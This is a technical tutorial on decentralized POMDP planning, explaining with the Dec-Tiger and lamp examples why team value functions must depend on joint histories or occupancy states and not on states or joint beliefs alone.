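In Dec-Tiger, the best joint action in either state is to open the treasure door together for +20. The tiger then moves to a random door, but the equation again uses the best action for its new position. Over three stages the value is 60, whereas the best the agents can achieve is 5.19. Getting 60 requires always opening the treasure door, and no agent can determine which door that is from its history. In this calculation, listening is worth 22 points less than opening the treasure door, because the agents already choose as if they knew what they would learn by listening. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* likewise observes that state values give no credit for listening in the tiger problem.

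In the lamp problem, the equation also selects the wrong policy. At stage 1, the state contains the bit, so the best guess in every state earns 1. At stage 0, leaving the lamp off is therefore worth 1.0 and turning it on is worth 0.9, whatever the bit is. Agent 1 never lights the lamp, agent 2 always sees a dark lamp, and its best guess is 0, which is right with probability 0.6. Listing all four of agent 1's rules, each with agent 2's best response, shows what the team has missed:

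| Agent 1 lights the lamp | Expected penalty | Agent 2's best response | Probability of a correct guess | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | Guess 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Only for a 1 | 0.04 | Guess 1 if the lamp is on | 1 | 0.96 |
| Only for a 0 | 0.06 | Guess 0 if the lamp is on | 1 | 0.94 |
| Always | 0.1 | Guess 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The size of an overestimate doesn't reliably indicate how much reward the resulting policy will lose. In the lamp problem, the value of 1.0 is only 0.04 above the optimum, but the policy that comes with it loses more than a third of the attainable reward.

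The error lies in where the maximum stands. If the lamp is always dark, agent 2 has to make one guess for both values of the bit, so the team gets the maximum of an average:

$$\max_{g \in \{0,1\}} \Pr(\text{bit}=g) = \max(0.6,\,0.4) = 0.6.$$

The MDP equation averages two maxima, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, because it allows a separate guess for each value of the bit. An average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the average, so the result is still an upper bound, and search algorithms use it as one.

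Agent 1 does see the bit, so it can choose a different action for each value, but it cannot optimize each choice separately. Lighting the lamp for a 1 is useful only if agent 1 leaves it dark for a 0. The value of an action in one state thus depends on what the agent would do in another, and an equation that treats each state on its own cannot represent that dependence.

### Why the joint belief is not enough

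A value function over beliefs works for a single agent, so a planner for a team might try one over joint beliefs. The table shows four joint histories at the last stage of Dec-Tiger and the actions the agents take after each under the optimal policy.

| Agent 1 heard | Agent 2 heard | Joint belief in "tiger left" | Joint action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Left, left | 0.999 | Both open right | 19.93 |
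| Left, left | Left, right | 0.970 | Agent 1 opens right, agent 2 listens | 5.68 |
| Left, left | Right, right | 0.5 | Agent 1 opens right, agent 2 opens left | −100 |
| Left, right | Left, right | 0.5 | Both listen | −2 |

In the last two rows the sounds cancel out, so the joint belief is one half in both. Yet one history is worth −100 and the other −2, so no function of the joint belief can give both values.

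Under an arbitrary policy, two histories with the same belief can have different values, because an agent following the policy may act differently after each and so earn different rewards. A history's value is therefore not always the average of state values weighted by the belief, since that average would be the same for both histories. Baisero and Amato prove this for single agents, and Lyu and colleagues extend the argument to teams.

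A single agent can remove such a gap by following the better of the two plans in both cases, so its optimal policy needs only the belief. The gap remains in Dec-Tiger even though the policy is already optimal.

A controller that saw all four sounds would have both agents listen whenever the joint belief was one half, because listening earns −2, while opening the same door together earns −15 on average. The joint belief is one half when, for example, agent 1 has heard "left" twice and agent 2 has heard "right" twice. But agent 1 knows only its own two sounds, so it must take the same action whatever agent 2 heard. Given agent 1's sounds, the probability is 0.70 that agent 2 also heard "left" twice, 0.26 that it heard one of each, and only 0.04 that it heard "right" twice.

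Suppose agent 1 listens after hearing "left" twice, while agent 2 keeps its policy. If agent 2 has heard "right" twice, the expected reward improves from −100 to −46. But if agent 2 has also heard "left" twice, which is much more common, it falls from 19.93 to 8.89. Averaged over all the sounds agent 2 might have heard, the expected reward falls from 11.06 to 3.72. Agent 1 hears "left" twice with probability 0.3725, so the value of the joint policy drops from 5.19 to 2.46.

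Oliehoek and colleagues found the same pattern at horizon 4. For each joint history that an optimal policy can reach, they plotted the optimal value against the joint belief, and some beliefs had several values.

Given a joint action, the joint belief still determines the expected reward and the probability of every next joint observation. But it leaves out how the observations are divided among the agents, and therefore which joint actions they can carry out. The full joint history contains this information. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* points out that a full history always supports a recursion, but this recursion merely runs over the tree of histories without compressing them.

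### How to read the usual shorthand

Papers still print equations that look like the faulty recursion. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, describe the optimal joint policy of a Dec-POMDP by an expression of this form:

$$\pi^* \leftarrow \arg\max_{a} \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \sum_{o'} \Pr(s',o' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s',\vec{o}\,') \Big).$$

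Here $\vec{o}\,'$ is the joint observation history extended by $o'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Taken literally, the formula assigns a joint action to each pair of state and joint observation history, but no agent knows either.

On that reading, the history would have no effect. With a finite horizon, the best joint action at the last stage maximizes $R(s,a)$, which does not involve the history. The value at the last stage therefore depends only on the state, and the same argument applies to every earlier stage. The formula reduces to the MDP equation, and without discounting it gives 60 for Dec-Tiger at horizon 3.

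The accompanying text makes clear that this is not what Al-Husseini and colleagues mean. Each agent selects its actions using its own history, and the objective is to find a set of individual policies. The formula is best read as shorthand for a maximization over whole joint policies:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi=\langle \pi_1,\dots,\pi_n\rangle} \sum_s b_0(s)\, V_0^\pi(s,\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the empty initial history. The values inside the sum may depend on the state, because the planner is averaging over states. The policies may not. Al-Husseini and colleagues' planning algorithm extends an existing search over joint policies, so it does not depend on the literal formula.

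They also give an equation for a team whose members share all their actions and observations. It maximizes over joint actions at each joint belief. The literal reading is correct in this case because every agent knows the joint belief. If we read both equations literally, agents that cannot communicate would do at least as well as agents that share everything.

### When states are enough

If every agent sees the state, the team can plan with the MDP equation, although Oliehoek and colleagues note that the planner has to guard against coordination errors. Suppose two agents earn a reward for meeting at either of two places. Both places are optimal, but if each agent chooses independently, they may go to different places. The planner can prevent this by choosing a single joint action for each state and giving each agent its part.

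State values can be correct even when agents observe the state in a different form. Baisero and Amato prove this for a single agent that acts on its latest observation, provided that observations and states correspond one to one, and call such a problem "an MDP in disguise". A camera image of an entire workspace with nothing hidden from view might meet this condition.

A value function over states can give the wrong answer even when the agents' pooled observations reveal the state. In the lamp problem, if agent 1 can still see the bit at stage 1, the two agents together always know both the bit and the lamp's setting. The MDP equation still leads them to keep the lamp off, which is wrong because agent 2 has to guess without seeing the bit.

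A further exception covers agents that cannot affect or observe one another. Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec (2012), in *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search*, consider problems in which the state consists of one local state $z_i$ per agent. Each agent sees its own local state, which changes independently of the others:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \prod_{i=1}^n P_i(z_i' \mid z_i,a_i).$$

The reward can still depend on all the agents at once. In one example, two robots try to meet on a grid. Each knows its own location but not the other's, and neither affects the other's movements.

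Dibangoye and colleagues prove that each agent's optimal policy then needs only its current local state and the stage. The proof works backward from the last stage. To choose an action there, agent 1 averages over agent 2's possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. Agent 1's own history gives no information about agent 2's, so these probabilities don't depend on it. Only agent 1's current local state affects which action is best. If the rules for later stages ignore the earlier history, the same argument applies one stage earlier.

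The argument also requires the agents' starting states to be independent, as they are when the planner knows exactly where each agent starts. Otherwise, an agent's own starting state could be a clue to its partner's, and so worth remembering. The argument does not apply to Dec-Tiger, because both agents listen to the same tiger and either can reset the problem. It also does not apply to the lamp problem, because agent 1's action changes what agent 2 sees.

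Even when the conditions hold, the planner cannot choose a separate best joint action for each joint state. Suppose one robot can step west or east, and its partner will be in the western cell with probability 0.6 and in the eastern cell with probability 0.4. Maximizing at each joint state would send the robot to its partner's cell every time. But the robot sees only its own location, so the best it can do is step west and meet its partner with probability 0.6. Dibangoye and colleagues therefore plan over probability distributions of joint states, choosing a rule for every agent at each stage. Independence lets them leave the histories out of those distributions.

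## Defining the optimal value function over joint histories

Dec-Tiger and the lamp problem both lack the independence that lets a planner ignore histories, so an optimal value function for either must depend on joint histories. Oliehoek and Vlassis (2007), in *Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, asked whether teams have value functions like those of single agents, and Oliehoek and colleagues then gave two definitions. The first describes the values that an optimal joint policy produces. The second adds the past joint policy as an input, so a planner can compute the values without already having an optimal joint policy.

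Both definitions use Q-values. The Q-value of a joint action is the expected total reward from the current stage onward if the agents take that action now and follow a specified policy afterward.

### A stage as a Bayesian game

A Bayesian game is a one-stage game in which each player has private information, called its type, and picks an action for each type it might have. In a game about hiring, a candidate's type might be whether they work hard. The players know the probability of every combination of types, but each player sees only its own type.

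If all players receive the same payoff $u(\theta,a)$ for joint type $\theta$ and joint action $a$, the best they can do is to choose their rules together:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} \sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta)\, u\big(\theta, \delta(\theta)\big), \qquad \delta(\theta) = \langle \delta_1(\theta_1),\dots,\delta_n(\theta_n)\rangle.$$

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that this solution is also a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which means that no player could gain by changing its own action for any of its types. If a player could, the same change would raise the sum, and $\delta^*$ would not be the maximum. However, a Bayes-Nash equilibrium is not always optimal, because improving on it may require two players to change their rules at once.

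In *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014) model each stage of a Dec-POMDP as a collaborative Bayesian game, with one game for each past joint policy. An agent's type is its individual history, so a joint type is a joint history, and its probability is the probability of reaching that history under the past joint policy. A solution assigns an action to every individual history, so it is a joint decision rule. The payoffs have to be Q-values because the agents' current actions also affect the rewards they can collect later.

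Their example is the third stage of Dec-Tiger, after both agents have listened twice. Each agent has four possible types, and the joint types have these probabilities:

| Agent 1 heard | Agent 2: left, left | Agent 2: left, right | Agent 2: right, left | Agent 2: right, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.261 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| Left, right | 0.047 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Right, left | 0.047 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
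| Right, right | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.261 |

If this is the last stage, the payoffs are expected immediate rewards. Each agent has three actions for each of four types, which makes 81 possible decision rules per agent and 6,561 joint decision rules. Under the best joint rule, each agent opens a door only if it heard the same sound twice, and the expected reward is 9.19.

At stage 0 of Dec-Tiger, each agent has only the empty history, so the game consists of choosing one joint action. In the lamp problem, agent 1 already has two types at stage 0, because it has seen the bit.

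### The values that an optimal joint policy produces

Before the last stage, the planner needs Q-values that include future rewards. The first definition takes them from an optimal joint policy $\pi^*$:

$$Q^*(\theta_t,a) = R(\theta_t,a) + \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid \theta_t,a)\, Q^*\big(\theta_{t+1}, \pi^*(\theta_{t+1})\big), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = (\theta_t,a,o).$$

Here $R(\theta_t,a) = \sum_s b(s \mid \theta_t) R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward under the joint belief, and the second term disappears at the last stage. The equation contains no maximum. It applies the backward method for evaluating a given joint policy, averaged over states, but allows the current joint action to differ from the one $\pi^*$ prescribes.

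In the lamp problem, the optimal joint policy has agent 1 light the lamp only for a 1 and agent 2 guess 1 only if the lamp is on. With agent 2's rule in place, the Q-values at stage 0 are:

| Bit | Leave the lamp off | Turn the lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Lighting the lamp for a 0 is worth −0.1, because the team incurs the penalty and agent 2 then guesses wrong. Lighting it for a 1 is worth 0.9. Solving the stage-0 game with these payoffs gives the right rule, with a value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96.

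The same payoffs give misleading values for the other rules. Lighting the lamp only for a 0 gets a value of −0.06, although the team would earn 0.94 with that rule if agent 2 adapted to it. Always lighting it gets 0.30 instead of 0.5. The first definition assumes agent 2 will later act as is best for the optimal rule, so it undervalues any rule for which a different response would be better. This doesn't matter if the planner only needs to find one optimal joint policy.

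### Solving the games from the first stage onward

Suppose a planner somehow has $Q^*$ but has lost the policy that produced it. It can recover an optimal joint policy by solving one Bayesian game per stage, starting with stage 0. The solution to each game becomes part of the past joint policy $\varphi_t$, which then determines the type probabilities of the next game:

$$\delta_t = \arg\max_{\delta} \sum_{\theta_t} \Pr(\theta_t \mid \varphi_t)\, Q^*\big(\theta_t,\delta(\theta_t)\big), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = (\varphi_t,\delta_t).$$

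This procedure is called forward-sweep policy computation. Rosemary Emery-Montemerlo had used it as a planning method, and Oliehoek and colleagues prove that it yields an optimal joint policy if the payoffs are the values in $Q^*$.

The proof is by induction on the stage. Suppose that following $\varphi_t$ up to stage $t$ and $\pi^*$ from then on is optimal. This is true at stage 0, where $\varphi_0$ is empty. Adding the rewards already earned under $\varphi_t$ to the sum being maximized gives the value of the joint policy that follows $\varphi_t$, then $\delta$ at stage $t$, then $\pi^*$ from stage $t+1$ on. This value cannot exceed the optimal value, and it equals the optimal value when $\delta$ is the rule from $\pi^*$. Any maximizing rule the planner picks must therefore also achieve the optimal value, so following $\varphi_{t+1}$ and then $\pi^*$ is optimal too. After the last stage,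 the planner's rules form a complete joint policy, which is optimal.

The argument holds even if several rules tie for the maximum and the planner picks one that differs from the rule in $\pi^*$. However, $Q^*$ must contain values for the histories that this other rule leads to, and those values must all come from the same $\pi^*$.

### Why the first definition gives no way to compute the values

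A planner can compute optimal values for an MDP by working backward, without already knowing an optimal policy, but this method fails at the first step for a team.

The payoffs at the last stage are no obstacle, since they are expected immediate rewards. But to step back to stage 0 in the lamp problem, the planner has to know what agent 2 will guess when the lamp is on. If agent 1 lights the lamp with probability $p_0$ for a 0 and $p_1$ for a 1, then guessing 1 is at least as good as guessing 0 when

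$$0.4\,p_1 \geq 0.6\,p_0.$$

So the best guess depends on agent 1's rule at stage 0, which a planner working backward has not yet chosen. The planner needs that rule to find the best stage-1 rule, but it can't compute the stage-0 values without the stage-1 rule.

In both MDPs and Dec-POMDPs, the best action now depends on later actions. Oliehoek explains in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs* that Dec-POMDPs differ because earlier decisions also change how the agents should act later. In an MDP, earlier actions affect which state the agent reaches, but the best action in that state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

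A single agent in a POMDP is safe for a similar reason. Its history may be more or less likely under different past policies, but the agent knows which history it is in and can pick the best action for that one alone. The probabilities of the other histories are irrelevant. In a team, agent 1 has to use the same action in every joint history that contains its own individual history $\theta_1$. With the other agents' rules fixed, its best action is

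$$\arg\max_{a_1} \sum_{\theta_{-1}} \Pr(\theta_{-1} \mid \theta_1,\varphi_t)\; Q\big(\langle\theta_1,\theta_{-1}\rangle, \langle a_1, \delta_{-1}(\theta_{-1})\rangle\big),$$

where $\theta_{-1}$ and $\delta_{-1}$ are the histories and decision rules of the other agents. The weights say how likely the partners' histories are, and these do depend on the past joint policy.

Researchers have proposed beliefs for individual agents that cover the other agents' histories or future policies as well as the state. Oliehoek and Amato (2016) point out in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* that nobody can compute such a belief without first assuming how the other agents behave, because the model specifies transition and observation probabilities but not policies. They conclude that these beliefs are useful mainly for "what-if" reasoning by the planner.

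### Making the past joint policy an input

The second definition carries out this what-if reasoning for every past joint policy. Since the best next rule depends on $\varphi_t$, the value function takes $\varphi_t$ as an argument. In the notation of Oliehoek's later restatement, which lists the past joint policy and the current decision rule separately, the value at the last stage is

$$Q^*_{h-1}(\theta,\varphi,\delta) = R\big(\theta,\delta(\theta)\big),$$

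and at every earlier stage it is

$$Q^*_t(\theta_t,\varphi_t,\delta_t) = R\big(\theta_t,\delta_t(\theta_t)\big) + \sum_{o} \Pr\big(o \mid \theta_t,\delta_t(\theta_t)\big)\, Q^*_{t+1}\big(\theta_{t+1},\varphi_{t+1},\delta^*_{t+1}\big),$$

with $\varphi_{t+1} = (\varphi_t,\delta_t)$. The next joint decision rule is the solution of the Bayesian game that $\varphi_{t+1}$ leads to:

$$\delta^*_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\delta} \sum_{\theta_{t+1}} \Pr(\theta_{t+1} \mid \varphi_{t+1})\, Q^*_{t+1}(\theta_{t+1},\varphi_{t+1},\delta).$$

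The optimal joint policy $\pi^*$ no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the definition is no longer circular. The planner lists every past joint policy the agents could have followed up to the last stage and solves the last-stage game for each. It then works backward one stage at a time. At each stage $t$, it already has the team's best continuation for each past joint policy and each possible $\delta_t$, so it can compute the values and solve the game. At stage 0 the past joint policy is empty, so only one game is left. Its solution is the first joint decision rule of an optimal joint policy, and the planner finds the remaining rules by looking up the solution for each past joint policy that results. This is practical only for very small problems, because there are so many games that, as Oliehoek and Vlassis had already argued, the search may take as much work as trying every joint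 policy.

The optimal value function takes the current joint decision rule $\delta_t$ as an argument because the value depends on more than the joint action $\delta_t(\theta_t)$ that the rule prescribes for the history in question. The rule's prescriptions for other histories affect which histories are likely at the next stage, and therefore which rule the agents should use there. At the last stage there is no next rule to choose, so the value depends only on the joint history and the joint action.

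In Dec-Tiger, the past joint policy first contains information that the joint history lacks at stage 2. At stage 0 each agent has only the empty history, so a deterministic rule is a single action, which the joint history at stage 1 records. From stage 1 on, an agent's rule can assign different actions to different sounds, but a joint history records only the actions the agents took after the sounds they heard.

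Researchers have extended this formulation to two-player zero-sum games. *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information* (2016) defines values over past joint policies and has the same dependence, since the rational decision rule for the next stage can be determined only once the current stage's rule is part of the past joint policy. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) still makes values depend on one player's earlier decision rules, together with the public history and the opponent's private history. Its algorithm fixes that player's current policy, computes the value the policy guarantees against a best-responding opponent, and uses that as the future value when improving the decision rule for one stage. The first definition of $Q^*$ similarly holds the future policy fixed, but this algorithm is still improving the policy it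 fixes.

### The lamp problem, one history at a time

The lamp problem has four past joint policies at stage 1, one for each of agent 1's rules. For each policy, agent 2 solves a small game, and the solution gives the best responses listed earlier. The table shows the resulting values from stage 0 on for each setting of the bit, and the last column weights them by 0.6 and 0.4.

| Agent 1 lights the lamp | Value if the bit is 0 | Value if the bit is 1 | Average |
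|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Only for a 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Only for a 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Always | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

When the bit is 1, agent 1 sees a 1 and turns the lamp on under both the second and fourth rules. The state is the same under both, and so is everything that either agent has seen or done, but the value is 0.9 under one rule and −0.1 under the other. The values differ because agent 2 responds to the light by correctly guessing 1 if agent 1 lights the lamp only for a 1, but wrongly guesses 0 if agent 1 always lights it.

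The two rules differ only in what agent 1 would have done if it had seen a 0. It did not see a 0 here, so the difference does not appear in the state or the joint history. The difference still affects the value because a lit lamp looks the same to agent 2 whichever bit caused it, so a good response has to weigh both possibilities by their probabilities.

This is consistent with the earlier result that the joint belief is independent of the policy. Given that agent 1 saw a 1, the bit is certain to be 1 under both rules. The policy changes how probable this joint history is compared with the others that agent 2 cannot distinguish from it.

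The best entry in each column is 1, the same value the MDP equation gave. But no single rule achieves 1 in both columns, because agent 2 would have to respond to a dark lamp in opposite ways.

When two rules are equally good for agent 2, the value of a single joint history can depend on how the planner breaks the tie, although the sum over all histories cannot. Suppose both values of the bit had probability 0.5 and agent 1 always lit the lamp. The team would then earn 0.4 on average whichever value agent 2 guessed, but the value when the bit is 1 would be 0.9 if agent 2 guessed 1 and −0.1 if it guessed 0. This dependence is harmless as long as the planner uses the same solution for every history.

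### What the first definition leaves open

An optimal joint policy can prescribe poor actions for histories that never occur under it. In Dec-Tiger with a horizon of 3, agents following the optimal joint policy listen at stages 0 and 1, so they never reach a history in which either agent opened a door at stage 1. The policy's value is 5.19 whatever actions it prescribes after such a history.

The first definition still needs a Q-value for opening a door at stage 1. Suppose both agents heard "left" at stage 0 and now open the right-hand door. The tiger is on the left with probability 0.97, so they earn 17.89 on average, and the problem resets. If $\pi^*$ prescribes listening after a door has been opened, they lose another 2 at the last stage, and the Q-value is 15.89. But $\pi^*$ might instead apply its usual rule to the sounds they heard, including the meaningless one after the reset. Each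 agent then has an even chance of hearing a second "left" and opening the right-hand door again. They lose 27.25 on average at the last stage, and the Q-value of the same joint action falls to −9.36.

Both versions of $\pi^*$ are optimal joint policies, so the first definition allows both values. Forward-sweep policy computation works with either, because its proof requires only that the values come from some optimal joint policy. However, the choice between them is arbitrary, so the definition doesn't reliably measure how well the team could do after opening a door.

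Nash equilibria in game theory have a similar problem, because they place no conditions on what players do in parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches. An equilibrium can depend on a threat that no sensible player would carry out. One remedy is to require an equilibrium in every subgame, which is a part of the game that begins when all players know what has happened so far. This remedy has little effect when players have private information. In the lamp problem, for example, no subgame begins at agent 2's decision, because agent 2 does not know the bit.

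Sequential rationality is stricter. It requires each player to choose optimally at every point where it might have to act, given its beliefs there about what it cannot see. Bayes' rule gives no beliefs at points that play reaches with probability zero. To define these beliefs, a sequential equilibrium uses policies in which every player makes every possible mistake with a small probability, and takes the limit as those probabilities approach zero.

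Oliehoek and colleagues call their second definition sequentially rational because it gives the best continuation after any past joint policy, including a bad one. In the Dec-Tiger example, if both agents open a door at stage 1 as their rules prescribe, neither knows anything about the tiger's new position in the last-stage game, so the solution is to listen. As Oliehoek notes, these equations determine optimal values even for joint histories that no optimal joint policy would produce.

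For a team, this requirement is stronger than sequential equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 never lights the lamp and agent 2 always guesses 0, whatever it sees. If agent 1 lit the lamp by mistake, and the mistake were equally likely for both bits, the probability of a 0 would still be 0.6, so guessing 0 would still be best. Agent 1 has no reason to light the lamp, since agent 2 would ignore it and the team would lose 0.1. Each agent acts rationally at every point, given what the other does, yet the team earns 0.6 when it could earn 0.96. To earn 0.96, both agents must change their rules together. The second definition makes that possible because it sets agent 2's response to each of agent 1's rules before the planner compares those rules.

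However, it does not cover every mistake in carrying out the plan. If the lamp is never lit under the past joint policy, a lit lamp has a reach probability of zero, so agent 2's response to it adds nothing to the sum and can be anything. A planner can account for such mistakes by giving them small probabilities in the past joint policy. Oliehoek's version of the equations allows randomized decision rules, and once every history has a positive probability, the maximization has to take all of them into account.

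### Why the maximum stands outside the sum

In the second definition, the planner chooses an entire joint decision rule by maximizing a sum over joint histories. It would be much easier to choose the best joint action for each joint history separately, but, like the maximum over states, this generally overestimates what the agents can achieve:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta \mid \varphi)\, Q\big(\theta,\delta(\theta)\big) \;\leq\; \sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta \mid \varphi)\, \max_{a} Q(\theta,a).$$

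At the last stage of Dec-Tiger, after two rounds of listening, the left-hand side is 9.19 and the right-hand side is 17.02, which is what a controller would get if it knew all four sounds.

Part of the gap comes from cases where one agent heard "left" twice and the other heard one of each. The joint belief puts probability 0.97 on the left, so a controller would have both agents open the right-hand door, which is worth 17.89. The agent with mixed sounds cannot tell this case from one where its partner heard "right" twice, so it listens, and the team gets 5.68.

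Moving the maximum inside the sum can also change which action looks best. In the three-stage problem, when both agents have heard "left" once at stage 1, opening the right-hand door together and listening afterward is worth 15.89, whereas listening again and then following the optimal policy is worth only 13.34. A planner that evaluated only this joint history would open the door.

To carry this out, each agent would have to open the right-hand door whenever it heard "left", and by the same reasoning the left-hand door whenever it heard "right". The agents hear different sounds with probability 0.255, and they would then open different doors and lose 100, plus another 2 for listening at the last stage. The full comparison is

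$$0.745 \times 15.89 + 0.255 \times (-102) = -14.175$$

for opening doors, against 7.19 for listening. The single history in which both heard "left" favors opening, but the agents cannot single it out.

The planner would still be wrong to maximize over decision rules separately for each joint history, as the lamp table shows. The same rule must apply to all the joint histories in the game, so a single maximization has to cover them all.

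Carrying out the sum gives the optimal value function a simpler form. Let $V^*_t(\varphi_t)$ be the highest expected reward from stage $t$ on after the past joint policy $\varphi_t$, with $V^*_h = 0$. Oliehoek and Amato write it as

$$V^*_t(\varphi_t) = \max_{\delta_t} \Big[ \sum_{\theta_t} \Pr(\theta_t \mid \varphi_t)\, R\big(\theta_t,\delta_t(\theta_t)\big) + V^*_{t+1}\big((\varphi_t,\delta_t)\big) \Big].$$

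This is a Bellman equation for the planner. Its "state" is the past joint policy, its "action" is the next joint decision rule, and the transition is deterministic, because adding a given rule to a past joint policy always gives the same longer one. Oliehoek explains that the letter Q is used because the decision rule takes the place of the action in an ordinary Q-function. For the lamp problem, maximizing over the four averages in the table gives 0.96. The past joint policy affects the rest of the problem only through the distribution it produces over states and histories, called the occupancy state.

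## Recovering a Bellman equation by planning over distributions of states and histories

A Bellman equation with the past joint policy as its state is correct but wasteful, because it treats two past joint policies as different states even if the difference has no effect on the rest of the problem. In Dec-Tiger, for example, the problem resets if either agent opens either door. Eight of the nine joint actions at stage 0 therefore reset the problem, but each gives a separate past joint policy.

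All the planner needs from the past joint policy $\varphi_t$ is how likely it makes each combination of state and joint history. This is the occupancy state:

$$\sigma_t(s,\theta) = \Pr(s_t=s,\ \theta_t=\theta \mid \varphi_t, b_0).$$

### Why the occupancy state is enough

Suppose the agents now apply a joint decision rule $\delta_t$. The expected immediate reward is

$$R(\sigma_t,\delta_t) = \sum_{s,\theta} \sigma_t(s,\theta) \sum_a \delta_t(a \mid \theta)\, R(s,a),$$

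and the next occupancy state, written $T(\sigma_t,\delta_t)$, is

$$\sigma_{t+1}\big(s',(\theta,a,o)\big) = \sum_s \sigma_t(s,\theta)\, \delta_t(a \mid \theta)\, P(s' \mid s,a)\, O(o \mid a,s').$$

The second formula is the forward recursion for evaluating a joint policy. Neither formula contains $\varphi_t$. Apart from $\sigma_t$, they use only the model and the rule just chosen. If two past joint policies produce the same occupancy state, any given rule therefore earns the same expected reward after both and leads to the same next occupancy state. The argument repeats at every later stage, so each possible continuation is worth the same after both, and so is the best one. The optimal value is thus a function of the occupancy state:

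$$V_t^*(\sigma_t) = \max_{\delta_t} \Big[ R(\sigma_t,\delta_t) + V_{t+1}^*\big(T(\sigma_t,\delta_t)\big) \Big], \qquad V_h^* = 0.$$

Oliehoek proves that the values of single joint histories also depend on the past joint policy only through such a distribution. The proof works backward from the last stage. If two past joint policies give every joint history the same probability, and the agents then apply the same rule under both, the probabilities also match at the next stage. The two Bayesian games at that stage then have the same weights and, by the induction hypothesis, the same payoffs, so the same rule solves both. If several rules tie, the planner has to break the tie the same way in both games.

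### The lamp problem

In the lamp problem, the occupancy state at stage 1 reduces to four probabilities, one for each combination of the bit and the lamp's setting. Agent 2's history is the lamp's setting, and agent 1's history adds no information because it consists of the bit and the action that set the lamp.

Agent 2 picks a guess $g$ for each lamp setting $\ell$. It can tell the settings apart, so it can choose the better guess for each one separately:

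$$V_1^*(\sigma) = \sum_{\ell \in \{\text{dark},\,\text{lit}\}} \max_{g \in \{0,1\}} \sigma(\text{bit}=g,\ \text{lamp}=\ell).$$

| Agent 1 lights the lamp | 0, dark | 1, dark | 0, lit | 1, lit | Last-stage value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Only for a 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Only for a 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Subtracting the expected penalty for lighting the lamp gives the four values found earlier, 0.6, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.5. The second rule has the highest value and is therefore the maximizer at stage 0.

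The bit is 0 with probability 0.6 in every row, so a planner that tracked only the distribution over bits could not distinguish a signal from a lamp that is always off. A distribution over complete states would be enough in this special case because the state includes the lamp's setting, which is all that agent 2 sees.

### Dec-Tiger in 23 occupancy states

In Dec-Tiger, even a distribution over complete states is not enough to determine the value of the remaining stages. With a horizon of 3, the tiger is behind each door with probability one half at stage 1, whatever the agents do at stage 0. But if both agents listened, they have each heard an informative sound, and the remaining two stages are worth 7.19. If either opened a door, the sounds are uninformative and the best the agents can do is listen twice, for −4. Listening together at stage 0 is therefore worth −2 + 7.19 = 5.19. The best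 alternative is to open the same door together, which has an expected immediate reward of −15 and a total value of −15 − 4 = −19.

The nine joint actions at stage 0 lead to only two occupancy states if the planner leaves the agents' actions out of their histories. If it keeps them, each joint action leads to a different occupancy state, but only because the histories record the action. Oliehoek therefore uses the distribution over states and joint observation histories for deterministic policies, which need only the agents' observations.

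At stage 2 there are 729 past joint policies but only 20 distinct distributions. The sounds at stage 2 are informative only if both agents listened at stage 1. An agent's rule can have it listen after both possible sounds, only after "left", only after "right", or after neither. If each agent listens after at least one sound, there are 3 × 3 = 9 different sets of joint observations after which both agents listen. Otherwise this set is empty, which makes ten possibilities. Each can follow an informative or a meaningless first sound, so there are 20 distributions. With one occupancy state at stage 0 and two at stage 1, the three-stage problem has 1 + 2 + 20 = 23 occupancy states.

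The reduction varies greatly between problems. Oliehoek counted the distinct distributions for six standard benchmarks, with these results at stage 2:

| Benchmark | Past joint policies | Distinct distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 729 | 20 |
| Broadcast channel | 64 | 56 |
| Recycling robots | 729 | 441 |
| Fire fighting | 729 | 729 |
| GridSmall | about 15,600 | 4,096 |
| Hotel 1 | about 59,000 | 4 |

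At stage 3, Dec-Tiger has 4.78 million past joint policies, but they give only 4,520 distinct distributions over states and histories. In the fire-fighting problem, every past joint policy gives its own distribution, so merging them doesn't help.

### A deterministic problem, solved before execution

The planner now faces an MDP whose states are occupancy states and whose actions are joint decision rules. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues call it the occupancy MDP in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* and prove that solving it is equivalent to solving the Dec-POMDP. Its state space is continuous because probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, but from a given start the planner can reach only finitely many occupancy states with deterministic rules.

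The transitions between distributions are deterministic, even though the tiger moves at random and the agents mishear, because the distribution already accounts for this randomness. In a POMDP, a single agent's next belief depends on what it observes. The planner here observes nothing between stages, so its current distribution and the rule it picks determine the next distribution. The solution is therefore a fixed sequence of joint decision rules. The agents still react to what they observe, because each rule specifies how.

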